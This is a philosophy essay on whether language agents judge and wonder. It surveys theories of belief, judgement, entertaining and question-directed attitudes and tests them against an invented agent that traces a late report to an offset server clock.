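# Whether language agents judge and wonder

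## Thoughts as events, and what a language agent is

A language agent is a computer program that runs a large language model in a loop, with a goal, stored notes and tools such as a web browser, so it can work on a task over many steps. The model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Language agents write software, look things up and keep records of what they find. The text they produce as they work often reads like someone thinking aloud, with phrases such as "I wonder whether" and "so it must be", and philosophers have begun to ask whether those phrases describe anything happening in the system.

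Asking whether language agents think is awkward because "think" is used in different ways. A person can think that Paris is in France for her whole adult life, even while asleep, and she can also think of Paris for a moment one afternoon. A language agent might have thoughts in one of these senses but not the other.

### Standing states and occurrent acts

Suppose a woman locks her front door and takes the train to work. Throughout the journey she believes that the door is locked, even during the ten minutes when she dozes. Near the end she starts to worry, recalls trying the handle, and thinks, "Yes, it's locked." Her belief is a standing state, a mental state that lasts while she is thinking of other things or of nothing. Her thought is an occurrent act, a mental event that happens at a time. Philosophers who call it an act need not mean that she chose to have it or was even conscious of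 it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains the difference using dispositions in general. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, but "Corina is running a six-minute mile" cannot. The first is true only if there are conditions under which the second would be. In another example from the entry, Harry believes that plaid ties are hideous. He rarely thinks this consciously, and the rest of the time he has the belief without the thought.

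Kriegel (2013), in *Entertaining as a Propositional Attitude*, offers two quick tests for telling judgement from belief. We can say "she is judging that the door is locked", but "she is believing that the door is locked" sounds wrong. And someone in a dreamless sleep can believe something but cannot be judging it. Kriegel therefore uses "belief" for the state and "judgement" for the act, though he admits that he is partly stipulating this usage.

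How passing thoughts and lasting beliefs are related is less settled. The Stanford entry points out that, on a strict dispositional theory, a passing thought may show that someone has a belief without being a belief itself, much as one run shows what Corina can do. In *Conscious Belief*, Pitt treats the event as more basic than the state. He compares saying that an unconscious woman believes something to saying that she sings well. It tells us roughly what she affirms when she consciously considers the matter. Both views need the event as well as the state, and the event is harder to find in a machine, because a file on a disk is at least a plausible place to look for a lasting state.

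### Judging, entertaining and wondering

To judge is to take a proposition, on some occasion, to be true. The woman on the train judges that her door is locked. A proposition is the thing judged. It is true or false, and different sentences can express it. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", for example, express the same proposition.

She could also have the proposition in mind and take no view of it, which Kriegel calls entertaining it. His example is Spinoza's claim that ideas are ordered and linked in just the way that things are. A reader can hold that claim in mind, understand it tolerably well, and neither accept nor reject it. Kriegel distinguishes two kinds of entertaining, which are equally neutral. She is considering the claim if she wants to find out whether it is true, and contemplating it if she has no such aim, as when someone dwells on the idea of world peace because it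 is soothing.

Kriegel rejects defining entertaining as judgement without the affirmation, on two grounds. Someone contemplating world peace isn't withholding a verdict, because the question of a verdict hasn't come up. The definition would also cover doubting, which involves more than having a claim in mind. He is more willing to define judging as entertaining plus affirming, because someone who judges, doubts or supposes a proposition must have the whole of it in mind, or she could not know what she was judging, doubting or supposing. He gives this argument only qualified support, and he grants that some people may introspect and not find entertaining as a common core of these states.

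Eric Mandelbaum has denied that people can merely entertain a proposition. On his account, as Kriegel reports it, people believe every proposition as soon as they consider it, and reject some afterwards. Kriegel replies that anyone can tell by introspection that she is holding Spinoza's claim in mind without having a view on it. That is a fair but not decisive reply for human beings. It helps little with language agents, because the reliability of their introspective reports is part of the dispute.

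Philosophers call wondering a question-directed attitude, because its content is a question and not a proposition. The woman comes home to find the garden gate bolted, though she never uses the bolt, and wonders who bolted it. "Who bolted it" is neither true nor false. Kriegel quotes Quassim Cassam's remark that someone who wonders whether something is so is thinking about it without mentally affirming it. That distinguishes wondering from judging well enough, but it distinguishes wondering less clearly from considering, at least for questions that begin with "whether". The difference from considering is clearer for "who" and "why" questions, because the person may have no candidate answer in mind. Theories also differ on whether wondering is an activity or a kind of desire.

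The same words can express any of these acts. "The door is locked" may record a judgement in a diary, set a scene in a novel, or state a supposition after "if". A sentence does not by itself settle which act it expresses, or whether it expresses any, whoever or whatever wrote it.

### When judgement and belief come apart

Judgements don't always match beliefs, so evidence for one isn't always evidence for the other. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes cases in which they differ. Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling, and argues for it sincerely. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and a good essay from one of them surprises her more than the same essay from a white student would. This bias affects her grading. Kaipeng, persuaded by the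 Stoics, repeatedly judges that death is not bad, yet he trembles on the battlefield. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month and immediately realises that he must take another route, but he drives towards the bridge the next morning and again the day after.

Philosophers mostly agree about what these people judge but disagree about what they believe. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler think belief follows considered judgement, so Juliet believes in equality. Gendler attributes her conflicting responses to "alief", her word for automatic and habitual responses. David Hunter thinks Juliet holds the belief she disowns. Darrell Rowbottom thinks her confidence shifts with the setting, and Brie Gertler seems to think she has both beliefs at once. Schwitzgebel thinks it is a mistake to insist on a yes or a no. In his view, believing something means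 having a whole cluster of dispositions to act, reason and feel, and Juliet is in between because she has only some of them.

He makes useful objections to the rival views. He asks what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race, a question we cannot answer on Rowbottom's shifting view. He argues against Gendler that habits also respond to evidence. A driver who starts using a new car park may at once begin to set off in the right direction when leaving the office, without thinking about it. Juliet's judgements are also not all on one side, since she judges that the races are equal but makes judgements about particular students that go against this.

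Whichever reading is right, the cases show two inferences to avoid in the study of machines. A sincere judgement does not establish a settled belief, as Juliet and Ben both show, and a belief does not establish that the corresponding judgement ever occurs. An observer who saw only Juliet's grading might credit her with a belief in inequality, and might even be right if Hunter is, but would be wrong to add that she ever judges the races unequal, because she judges the opposite when she thinks about the general question.

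Kriegel holds that someone believes a proposition only if she is disposed to judge it. If he is right, then Hunter is wrong about Juliet, and good evidence that a system has beliefs would be some evidence that it is disposed to judge. It would still not show that the system made any judgement at a given time. Kriegel also finds it plausible that anyone disposed to judge a proposition believes it. Juliet is a difficulty for this second claim, since she has the disposition but, on Schwitzgebel's account, does not clearly have the belief.

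### Trains of thought, and thought without consciousness

The woman at the garden gate may wonder who bolted it, remember that her brother has a key, and judge that he has been round. These thoughts form a train. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, hold that thinking involves mental movement from one thought to the next as well as having individual thoughts. The movement may be inference, where the earlier thoughts support the later one or the thinker takes them to, or association, where one thought merely brings up another. A system could in principle have individual thoughts but no trains of thought. Engineers call any running of a model "inference", but as Gottlieb and colleagues note, whether it really is inference is part of what is at issue.

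The dispute over whether thought has to be conscious is older than language models. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can occur without consciousness. Kriegel's approach suggests otherwise, since he thinks we grasp what believing, desiring and entertaining are by experiencing the distinctive feel of each in the stream of consciousness. *The Ins and Outs of Conscious Belief* disputes Pitt's claim that beliefs are essentially conscious and argues, along Freudian lines, that beliefs can be both occurrent and unconscious. Peter Carruthers goes furthest, treating conscious judgement as an illusion in the Scientific American interview *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*. He wrote on Oxford University Press's blog that beliefs and decisions operate unconsciously, and that what reaches consciousness is sensory material such as images and inner speech, which we quickly interpret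 as signs of a belief or a decision.

If Carruthers is right, the woman on the train hears a sentence in her head and mistakes it for a judgement. The sentences a machine writes while working out an answer may likewise not be its judgements.

This dispute is only partly about words. A critic of the psychologist Nick Chater complained in Nautilus that Chater could call all thought conscious only by defining "thought" to fit that conclusion. But if judging is by nature conscious, evidence about what a language agent does or computes will not show that it judges unless there is also reason to think the agent is conscious.

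### How a language agent runs

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how the model itself works. The model turns each token, which is a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the other tokens' lists into each token's list, drawing more from the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the list for "it" comes to carry information about the class. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Engineers train the model first on an enormous body of writing, then on selected examples of good replies and on people's rankings of its answers. Training sets the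 model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these do not change in ordinary use.

A language model by itself only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on a language model as the model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, runs the tools, tracks the state of the task and repeats the cycle without a person steering each step.

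An invented example shows how the parts of a language agent work. A company has an agent with access to one of its servers, and an employee asks the agent why the nightly report is late.

1. The harness assembles a text from its general instructions, a list of tools, any saved notes and the employee's question. This text is the context.
2. The model runs on the context, one forward pass for each new token, and every token joins the context before the next pass.
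3. Among the first tokens are these: "I wonder whether the server's time zone changed." This is written reasoning, text that comes before the answer and can influence it.
4. Further passes produce a request, in a fixed format, to read the server's clock. The harness recognises the format and runs the command. This is a tool call.
5. The harness adds the result to the context.
6. The model runs again on the longer text and produces: "The clock is an hour off."
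7. A last tool call saves a note to a file: "Nightly report late: server clock an hour off." The harness can put the note into the context the next time someone asks about the report.

The sentence in step 3 is a candidate for wondering, the one in step 6 is a candidate for judging, and the two with the check between them are a candidate for a train of thought. The sentence in step 6 does not quite answer the one in step 3, because a missed change to summer time would put the clock an hour out just as a changed time zone would. The note is a candidate for a standing state. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its stored memory that states what it believes, because of how the program uses that sentence to guide what the agent does. Their main examples were the 2023 agents of a simulated town called Smallville, one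 of which invited its neighbours to a Valentine's Day party. Those agents ran on a model that is now several generations old and acted only by describing their actions in words, while today's agents run code and browse the web. The argument about memory also applies to the newer systems. But it is an argument about belief, and given the cases of Juliet and Ben, it would be rash to read it as an argument about judging.

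### Where an occurrent act could be

A language agent may be able to judge and wonder even if its underlying model was trained to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer from this training that the model does nothing else. The inference fails because the model also goes through later training, and because the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. Calling a file "beliefs" or a routine "reflection" also doesn't show that the file contains beliefs or that the routine reflects.

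A language agent's judging might happen inside a forward pass. Before the first word of "The clock is an hour off" appears, the network's internal activity may already represent that the clock is wrong, and that representation may shape everything the agent goes on to write. If this activity counted as judging, the act would be finished, or well under way, before there was a sentence to read. But the activity might belong to a component and not to the agent. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to sight, where the early visual system has to infer the layout of a scene from ambiguous input, but nobody concludes that a person makes inferences whenever she sees.

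The written reasoning is the obvious candidate for a judgement, and the easiest to inspect. Writing "The clock is an hour off", in that setting and with those consequences, may itself be a judgement, just as some people seem to think by saying things. Or the sentence may only report a judgement made elsewhere in the system, or imitate the report a person would have given. Carruthers's view of inner speech would favour one of the last two possibilities.

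The act might also belong to the whole loop of model, harness, tools and files. This suits wondering better than judging, because wondering can go on for a while and tends to lead to looking for an answer. In the record, the wondering would begin with the question in step 3 and end when the answer arrived. But while the harness waits for the server to reply, the network may not be running at all. Either the wondering stops during the wait and resumes afterwards, or during the wait it consists of only a line of text and a program waiting for a result. Whether such a loop could be a thinker depends on one's general theory of mind.

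## What it takes to judge

Gottlob Frege, the German logician, distinguished grasping a thought, which is understanding it, from judging, which is acknowledging that the thought is true. By "a thought" he meant a proposition, not an event in anyone's mind, so two people can grasp the same one. Ball, in *Judgment*, compares acknowledging a thought's truth to acknowledging a person when greeting them.

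Conditionals show the difference. Suppose the agent in the invented record, which is finding out why a report is late, writes: "If the clock is off, the report is late." Someone who accepts this sentence takes a view about how the two matters are connected, but does not thereby judge that the clock is off or that the report is late. Yet "the clock is off" means the same in the conditional as it does alone. This argument is valid only if those words have the same content in both premises: if the clock is off, the report is late; the clock is off; so the report is late. The speaker puts that content forward as true only in the second premise, so putting it forward must be something more than the content itself.

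Adding words to a sentence does not ensure that whoever produces it is making a judgement. "It is true that the clock is off" can follow "if" just as "the clock is off" can, and neither is asserted there. Frege put a special sign, the judgement stroke, in front of the formulas he was asserting, but a student can copy the sign along with the formulas without judging anything.

### Affirming, and affirming with an aim

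Philosophers disagree about what acknowledging a proposition adds to grasping it. One natural answer is a conscious act of affirming, like silently asserting the proposition to oneself. An example from Stuart Hampshire, discussed in Cassam's *Knowing What You Believe* (2011), supports a view like this. A passenger on a plane cannot help thinking that it will crash, though she knows she has no real evidence that it will. She may even say the words to herself. The proposition is consciously in her mind, but she does not endorse it, and what is missing seems to be the act of affirming.

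Philosophers more often assume than argue that the affirming has to be conscious. Jenkins (2018), in *The Role of Judgment in Doxastic Agency*, lists this among the platitudes about judgement. Dorsch (2009), in *Judging and the Scope of Mental Agency*, defines a judgement as consciously taking a content to be true, and says he is leaving the defence of this assumption for another occasion. McGrath (2022), in *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment*, sets the question aside as controversial.

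Judging takes more than affirming, because people affirm things for all sorts of purposes. In an example from McGrath, someone who knows he was at fault affirms "it wasn't my fault" to make himself feel better, which hardly counts as judging that it wasn't.

Ernest Sosa's remedy is to make an aim part of judging. In his view, to judge that something is so is to affirm it in an attempt to get it right through competence rather than luck. He compares judging to archery, where a shot may hit the target, may show skill, and at best hits the target because of the skill. The demand for competence separates judging from guessing. A guesser also wants to be right, but someone whose evidence only slightly favours an answer will guess it without yet judging it true. Nishi Shah and David Velleman hold a simpler version in which the aim is just truth. They use it to explain why someone who asks herself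 whether to believe that it will rain goes straight to asking whether it will rain.

McGrath thinks this gives judging the wrong relation to evidence. In his example, a visitor to St. Louis wants to go to the best café in town, and her friend Eve tells her it is Blueprint. Eve's remark leads her to go there only because it leads her to believe that Blueprint is the best, or probably is. If she had thought Eve was joking, the remark would not have had this effect. McGrath generalises that when someone does something to achieve an aim, evidence that it will achieve the aim leads her to act only by first leading her to believe that it will, or probably will.

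Now suppose she learns that a candidate is far ahead in the polls and, aiming to affirm the truth about whether he will win, affirms that he will. By the same reasoning, the polls can lead her to affirm this only through a belief that he will win, or that he probably will. If she believes that he will win, she already believes what she was supposed to be making up her mind about. If she believes only that he probably will, she has to leap from "probably" to "will", even when the polls are good enough to support the stronger conclusion directly. In ordinary judging, she hears about the polls and judges that he will win, without this intermediate step.

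A defender of the aim could reply that judging merely displays a belief that has already formed. McGrath answers that people who are looking into a question want to reach a judgement because that is how they make up their minds, not because it would be a sign that they had done so. This is a good answer, but he argues only that judging isn't done with an aim, which leaves open whether it is an act. He also doesn't address views on which the aim belongs to some subsystem of the thinker, or is only a function, as pumping blood is a function of the heart. Training might give a machine an aim of that kind. But if McGrath is right, an instruction in an agent's context to report only what is true would not be enough, because it would at most give the agent a purpose in affirming things, and affirming for a purpose isn't judging.

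### Why nobody judges at will

Dorsch starts from the contrast that we have direct control over supposing and imagining, but not over judging. We can suppose on request that Goethe once visited Stoos, in central Switzerland, but to judge that he did, we would first have to look into the matter or do something drastic, such as taking a judgement-inducing drug.

The usual explanation is that judgements are subject to a norm of truth, so anyone who tries to form one must be trying to form it only if it is true. In one of Dorsch's counterexamples, taken from David Papineau, an elderly man suspects that learning his real risk of cancer would upset him, so he avoids evidence that might disturb his cheerful view that the risk is low. Someone else might visit a hypnotist. Both set out to have a certain judgement whether or not it is true, and both may succeed. But they have to do so indirectly, and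 the norm of truth does not explain why.

Dorsch explains why we can't judge at will by appealing to how judging feels. We experience our judgements as responses to evidence, and we experience what we imagine or suppose at will as a direct response to what we want. We can't experience anything in both ways at once, so nothing we form simply because we want to can feel like a judgement. An advantage of this explanation is that it doesn't rely on a norm whose existence some philosophers doubt. The difficulty is that a judgement can feel like a response to evidence without being one. Dorsch accepts that this may happen when a drug causes the judgement. His explanation also wouldn't apply to a thinker that could judge without consciousness.

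The contrast he starts from is still useful. A language model will write "Goethe once visited Stoos" on request about as readily as a person will suppose it, and we can learn nothing from this about whether the model judges. Better evidence would be an attitude to the proposition that the request didn't change, just as a historian keeps her opinion about Goethe's travels when she agrees to suppose otherwise.

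### Judging and coming to believe

Someone who judges that something is true usually comes to believe it. Many philosophers hold that the judgement is an event that normally causes the belief, and Jenkins reads Cassam and Josefa Toribio as holding this view. The best reason for it is that the belief sometimes fails to follow. Shah and Velleman describe a passenger who judges that her plane will not crash but, because of a phobia, believes that it will. If judging caused belief, we would expect such failures occasionally.

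Jenkins objects that the causal view makes successful deliberation mysterious. Someone who asks herself whether a train has left wants to find out, and when she judges that it has, she takes herself to have finished. On the causal view she has not finished, because her judgment is only something that should, if all goes well, cause a belief a moment later. Jenkins admits that this objection is not decisive, but he thinks it is enough to make another view worth having.

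Jenkins holds that when someone comes to believe something by judging it, the judging and the coming to believe are the same event, described in two ways. He compares getting married, which does not cause a couple to be married in the way that a virus causes a fever. Matthew Boyle had argued that no such view could work, because the thinker either believes the proposition at the moment of judging or doesn't. If she does, she already believes it and isn't making up her mind. If she doesn't, the judging can only be a cause of the belief. Jenkins replies with the example of an employer who can dismiss someone by saying "You're fired". The employee is out of a job when the employer says it, but not before. Likewise, the thinker believes when she judges, but not before. The reply seems right to me to the extent that Boyle's dilemma depends on the word "already".

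The single-event view covers only judgements that produce a new belief, so it leaves out the woman on the train who thinks "Yes, it's locked", having believed it all along. Ball sketches a view that includes her, on which to judge is to activate a belief, whether new or old. On this view, the thinker need not put the proposition into words, so animals might judge, and she need not have asked herself beforehand whether it is true. Ball gives the case of someone who wonders who took the last cookie and is struck by the answer that Cookie Monster did, without ever having asked whether Cookie Monster did. The view has trouble explaining judgement without belief. If Juliet, the professor whose grading shows bias, judges that the races are equal without quite believing it, there is no settled belief for her judgement to activate.

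Boyle (2011) takes a more radical view in *'Making up Your Mind' and the Activity of Reason*. He holds that a rational creature's beliefs are themselves acts of reason, and rejects the idea that we govern our beliefs only when we deliberate and reach a judgement. On that idea, he had written earlier, our agency can only touch our beliefs "at their edges". His view is attractive because we expect people to have reasons for what they believe now, and an account of how they once made up their minds does not always supply those reasons. But Koziolek points out in *Belief as an Act of Reason* that "act of reason" can mean either an exercise of a rational capacity or an activity that goes on in time, and that belief may be the first without being the second. *The Metaphysics of Responsible Believing* adds that the picture Boyle attacks is a caricature that no defender of the ordinary view would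 accept. If Boyle is right all the same, a line in an agent's notes file counts as a belief only if something continues to hold it true for reasons, and it is not enough that an earlier judgement put it there.

### Trusting one's own judgement

People talk of trusting their own judgement but not of trusting their own beliefs. Hinchman (2007) bases his account in *Judging as Inviting Self-Trust* on this difference. He argues that to judge is to invite oneself to rely on a conclusion, and to believe is to accept the invitation.

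Hinchman imagines a hiker who has lost the trail under fallen leaves. Giddy with good news, she looks around for a few seconds and concludes that the trail is to the right. Then she worries that her mood is making her careless and that she has settled for too little evidence, given how bad it would be to be wrong. If she worried instead that she had misread the evidence, the question would reopen and she would have only a hypothesis. As it is, she treats the question as closed but does not set off. Hinchman says that she judges that the trail is to the right without believing it.

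A critic could say that a hiker who stands still has not closed the question. Hinchman replies that the hiker's worry raises a different question, about how carefully she ought to be deliberating, and that she can be unsure about this while keeping her conclusion. This plausibly describes a passing state of mind, but it is less clear how long anyone could stay in it.

His full definition has three parts. Someone who judges a proposition is disposed to act as if she has conclusive warrant for it, meaning enough support to know it if it is true. She is also disposed to act as if she has that disposition. Finally, she is disposed to act as if accepting that she has the warrant gives her the warrant. The last part is hard to believe, and Hinchman himself asks how accepting that one has warrant could give one any. He thinks that relying on a trustworthy judge can supply it, even when the judge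 is oneself.

His picture applies to language agents in a surprisingly literal way. When the agent in the invented record saves its note about the clock, it leaves a conclusion for a later run to rely on or check again. But a program can leave a note without having judged anything, just as an answering machine can play back an invitation without inviting anyone.

### The line about the clock

These accounts differ, but they have a good deal in common. Someone who judges has a proposition in mind and accepts it rather than merely entertaining it. Her acceptance generally responds to evidence, even if a particular judgement, like the one caused by a drug, does not. Her judgements also normally affect what she goes on to believe and do, though there are exceptions, like the hiker who stays where she is.

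Some philosophers hold that judging also requires consciousness or agency. Dorsch and Jenkins require the judgement to be conscious, as do Shah and Velleman. Sosa requires an intentional action, and Christopher Peacocke, as Ball reports, counts judging among the mental actions that involve trying. Jenkins can do without this requirement because he holds that we reason intentionally and that judgements are parts of reasoning, much as a pianist plays a fast phrase intentionally without deciding on each finger movement. Hinchman requires a minimal self-consciousness, which he explains in terms of dispositions. The view that judging activates a belief requires neither consciousness nor agency, so it is the easiest for a machine to satisfy, provided that the machine has beliefs.

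The line "The clock is an hour off" from the invented record certainly has content for the employee who reads it. Whether it has content for the agent depends partly on whether the agent can use it as a claim about that clock. The agent should be able to infer its consequences, for instance that the times in the server's logs are also an hour off, and to recognise the same claim in other words or another language.

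Acceptance is harder to establish. The agent might write the line because stories about late reports usually mention a clock error at that point. An investigator could give it the same reading after telling it that the server was a dummy for a training exercise, or ask it to write a short story about the fault. It may well produce the same sentence in those settings. If it accepts the claim only in the real case, its next actions or the network's internal activity should differ between the cases.

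The agent asked for the server's time, but a single reading cannot show that a clock is wrong. The agent needed a second time to compare, perhaps one that the harness had put into the context. Without one, its report of an error was at best a guess, however confident it sounded. If there was a second time, an investigator could change either of the two and run the agent again. If the agent still reports an hour's error when the two times agree, it is not responding to the evidence.

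The effects on what follows are easy to find but also easy to overrate, because a supposition in the context can influence the next line as much as a judgement can. It would be stronger evidence of judgement if the agent stopped looking for other causes, corrected the clock, and used the corrected time in a later task that did not mention the fault. The evidence would be stronger still if the agent withdrew the note after learning that the second time was incorrect.

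These checks concern the conditions that the accounts share. None of them would show that the line was conscious, or that the agent was trying to get anything right.

### Whether a machine can be in touch with the truth

Some critics think such checks are unnecessary. *The Human and the Mechanical* (Giannakidou and Mari, 2024) argues that ChatGPT cannot judge anything to be true and can only imitate the results of judging.

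Their argument starts from assertion. Someone who says "It is raining" commits herself to its being true. Someone who says "It must be raining" commits herself less, because she is inferring it, so the sentence sounds wrong from someone looking at the rain. Choosing between the two takes a judgement about how things stand. They hold that this judgement draws on outside evidence about the world and on the speaker's own perspective, which includes her wishes, expectations and ideology. They write the result as μ(*p* | *C* ∩ *B*), which measures how likely the speaker takes a proposition *p* to be, given the outside information *C* and her own beliefs and preferences *B*. ChatGPT has *C*, in the form of text, but in their view it has no *B* and, worse, cannot go beyond the text to the world that would make the text true or false. The closest it could come to a notion of truth is whatever appears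 most often in its data. It therefore cannot lie either, because lying requires a view about what is true.

The claim about perspective is weaker than it looks. The formula allows a thinker with no preferences to weigh a proposition on the outside information alone. Whether a clock is an hour off is also a plain matter of fact, and Giannakidou and Mari themselves say that personal preferences play no part in judging such matters. Their example is whether someone has read *War and Peace*. They say preferences do matter for opinions, such as whether the book is a masterpiece.

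Their case is stronger on trust. Two people can hear the same report and differ over whether to believe it because they have different background beliefs about the source. An agent faces this problem whenever two of its tools give conflicting results. Its instructions and saved notes may specify which to prefer, and it will have some expectations about servers from its training. Engineers and employees supplied all of these, but that alone can't disqualify them as the agent's own perspective, since people get many of their expectations from teachers and colleagues.

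The complaint about the world is the more serious one, but it applies differently to agents with tools. Giannakidou and Mari were writing in early 2024 about a program that they took to work on text alone. When an agent reads a server's clock, its result depends on the clock. If the clock had been right, the result would have been different, and a well-functioning agent would have written a different line. The line therefore depends on the clock rather than on what turns up most often in a body of data. This is close to Giannakidou and Mari's own example of settling whether it is raining by looking out of the window.

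They could answer that the reading is only more text by the time it reaches the model. That is true, but an engineer who works from home also gets her readings as figures on a screen, and nobody concludes that she cannot judge whether the clock is wrong. They might reply that she, unlike the model, has lived with clocks and knows what it is to be late. If a thinker needs that sort of acquaintance before any of its words can be about the world, adding instruments will not help. But the claim that words depend on acquaintance for their content needs its own argument. Their remark that AI lacks the capacity for judgement by definition, because it is inanimate, does not supply one.

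Following Brian Cantwell Smith, they also require a judging system to tell an object from a representation of it. One can test this with an instrument such as a server log. Suppose the log says that a report ran at two, but the file it created is timestamped three. An agent that just repeats the latest figure is passing on text, whereas one that checks a third source to find out which record is wrong is treating the log as something that can be wrong about the server.

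## What it takes to wonder

Before it reported that the clock was off, the agent in the invented record wrote, "I wonder whether the server's time zone changed." A person who says this may have been thinking about the question for several minutes, or she may be politely hinting that somebody should look, or offering a guess she doesn't much care about. The words fit all three cases, so whether the agent wondered depends on what wondering is, which philosophers have only recently begun to debate in detail.

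### Attitudes to questions

Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, argues that suspended judgement is a neutral attitude directed at a question. She counts wondering and curiosity as question-directed attitudes too. Part of her evidence is grammatical: "Sam believes that snow is white" is good English, but "Sam suspends judgement that snow is white" is not. Sam can only suspend judgement about whether it is white, or what colour it is. The verb "wonder" is likewise followed by words such as "whether", "who" or "why".

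Friedman admits that the grammar isn't decisive. "Know" takes both declarative and interrogative clauses, and Teague (2024) points out in *Wondering and Epistemic Desires* that nobody thinks knowing who bolted the gate is a way of questioning anything.

Her second argument is stronger. To wonder about a question or suspend judgement about it, a person has to understand the question, but she doesn't have to understand all its possible answers. For example, the possible answers to the question of what the earth's core consists of include nickel, lead and sulphur. A person without the concept of sulphur can't have any attitude to the proposition that the core is sulphur, yet she can still wonder what the core consists of, or suspend judgement about it. This counts against the view that an attitude to a question is really an attitude to its possible answers, which are propositions, though that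 view sounds plausible for "whether" questions, which have only two answers.

Teague accepts this but thinks a wonderer must have at least partial answers in mind, meaning claims that rule some answers out. Anyone wondering what caused the Big Bang knows that the cause must be consistent with what we know about the universe. If someone had no view about what could count as an answer, it would be hard to say what she was doing besides repeating a sentence to herself.

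Wondering takes more than having a question in mind. Friedman compares wondering what time a lecture starts with merely understanding the question. Someone can understand the question while knowing that the lecture starts at noon, or while not caring when it starts. Wondering is more like asking, in that the wonderer usually wants the answer and thinks she doesn't have it. So evidence that a model understands a question, such as its ability to sort good answers from irrelevant ones, is not enough to show that it wonders.

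### Wondering about what one knows

"I know who won the election, but I wonder who won" sounds wrong. The philosopher Jason Stanley explained this by saying that nobody can wonder about what they already know. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, thinks people do it all the time. Friedman might wonder why a colleague missed a talk, having briefly forgotten that the colleague had told her about going on leave in Paris. When Friedman remembers, she learns nothing new, so she must have known the answer while she was wondering.

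Friedman concludes that it is possible but defective to wonder about a question while knowing its answer. She proposes an Ignorance Norm, under which someone who knows the answer to a question at a given time ought not to wonder about it, be curious about it or inquire into it at that time. On her account, wondering always involves suspending judgement, whereas knowing involves believing, so anyone who does both has conflicting attitudes, much like someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't.

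Archer objects to both the explanation and the norm in *Wondering about What You Know*. There is nothing wrong with saying "I'm wondering whether the bank is open. I believe it is, but I'm not sure." If wondering required suspended judgement, this speaker would be neutral on a question while also taking a side on it, and we ought to find her confused, but we don't.

Archer argues against the norm with another of Friedman's examples, in which someone Archer calls Beth spends twenty minutes wondering where her keys are before she remembers putting them in her tennis bag. Wondering is often the best way to jog one's memory, and may be the only one. Beth could also save time by asking her friend Alice, who was with her. Both are sensible, and both break the norm. Beth's only failure was to forget, and trying to remedy that isn't a second failure, just as apologising to a friend isn't a second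 offence against him.

Friedman's partial reply is that the norm implies only that something is wrong from the point of view of knowledge, not that Beth should stop. She also argues that inquiring while aware that one knows the answer could hardly be wrong unless there were already something wrong with inquiring while knowing it. Archer has the stronger case, though, because the awareness could be what makes inquiring wrong. While Beth can't access what she knows, she can't act on it, or she would look in the bag. She therefore has something to gain by wondering, unlike someone who already has the answer in mind.

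The dispute affects how we should read an agent's records. An earlier run may have saved a note about the time zone in a file that the harness has not put into the context. If the agent counts as knowing what the note says, it is in Beth's position, and having the answer in its own files doesn't show that it asked without wondering.

### Considering the answers

On the simplest account, wondering is wanting to know. Drucker (2022), in *Wondering on and with Purpose*, rejects this account because of two cases.

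In the first, a teacher hurrying to submit her students' grades before the system closes sees a gash on a friend's hand. She wants to know how the friend got it, but she has no time to wonder about it. So people can want to know without wondering. Drucker infers that wondering is an activity, something that takes up time. "Wondering whether bats evolved from mice" is a good answer to "What were you doing just now?", but "wanting to know whether bats evolved from mice" is not.

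In the second case, a man who has mislaid his phone passes the time by thinking about where the word "power" comes from. The "-er" looks Germanic to him, but then he remembers the French *pouvoir*. Drucker says he is wondering about the etymology but isn't curious about it. Any other question would have occupied him just as well, and he wouldn't mind being interrupted. If Drucker is right, people can also wonder without wanting to know.

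On Drucker's own account, someone who wonders about a question considers enough of its possible answers, as answers to that question. This considering is guided by mechanisms whose function is to improve her epistemic position on at least some of those answers, for example by making her beliefs about them more accurate or better supported. It stops when she becomes consciously certain that one of them is the complete answer, though other things can stop it too.

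Considering an answer, in Drucker's sense, means testing it, for instance by working out what would follow from it and comparing that with what one already believes. This distinguishes wondering from letting one's mind wander. Drucker includes the words "as answers" because someone might ask herself whether Hakeem will come to a party, and whether Lev will, without wondering whether the two friends she spoke to most recently will come, even though they are Hakeem and Lev. Drucker deliberately leaves vague how many answers one must consider.

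The guidance is the most distinctive part of the account. Someone could consider answers uselessly, by dwelling on the least likely ones or flitting between them. Wonderers mostly avoid this, but not by choosing each step. Drucker compares them to a runner whose body settles into a gait that saves energy, although she has never wanted to save energy and may be running to burn it off. He takes a feature's function to be, roughly, the effect that explains why it is there. Lion cubs' play can have the function of making them better hunters even if no cub wants to hunt better. Likewise, the mechanisms behind wondering can have the function of improving someone's beliefs even when all she wants is to pass the time.

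Drucker holds that wondering draws only on what the thinker already knows and believes, so gathering new evidence is part of inquiry, which often begins with wondering. He also doubts that wondering requires any special feeling, and allows that a creature with no experiences at all might wonder, depending on what considering requires.

### Craving the answer

In *Wondering as Appetitive Desire*, Deigan agrees with Drucker that wondering isn't just wanting to know, but thinks Drucker was too quick to reject the view that wondering is a kind of desire. He thinks it is an appetitive desire, like a craving or a yearning, to know the answer or find it out. Unlike wants in general, cravings come and go, and "I'm craving chocolate" can describe what is happening to someone now.

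This lets him answer the case of the busy teacher. Someone struggling to pay the rent can want a better life but have no time to yearn for one. In the same way, the teacher wants to know about the gash but doesn't yet have the craving.

He answers the case of the idle etymologist with Don Giovanni, who might lust after Zerlina to pass the time without caring whether he ever sleeps with her. Similarly, someone might start a game for the exercise and soon feel an urge to win. People often bring on a craving for reasons unrelated to satisfying it, and the man without his phone may have given himself a mild urge to know about "power". These examples show that he could have had such a desire, but not that he did, and Drucker can still say that a desire which leaves no frustration behind explains nothing.

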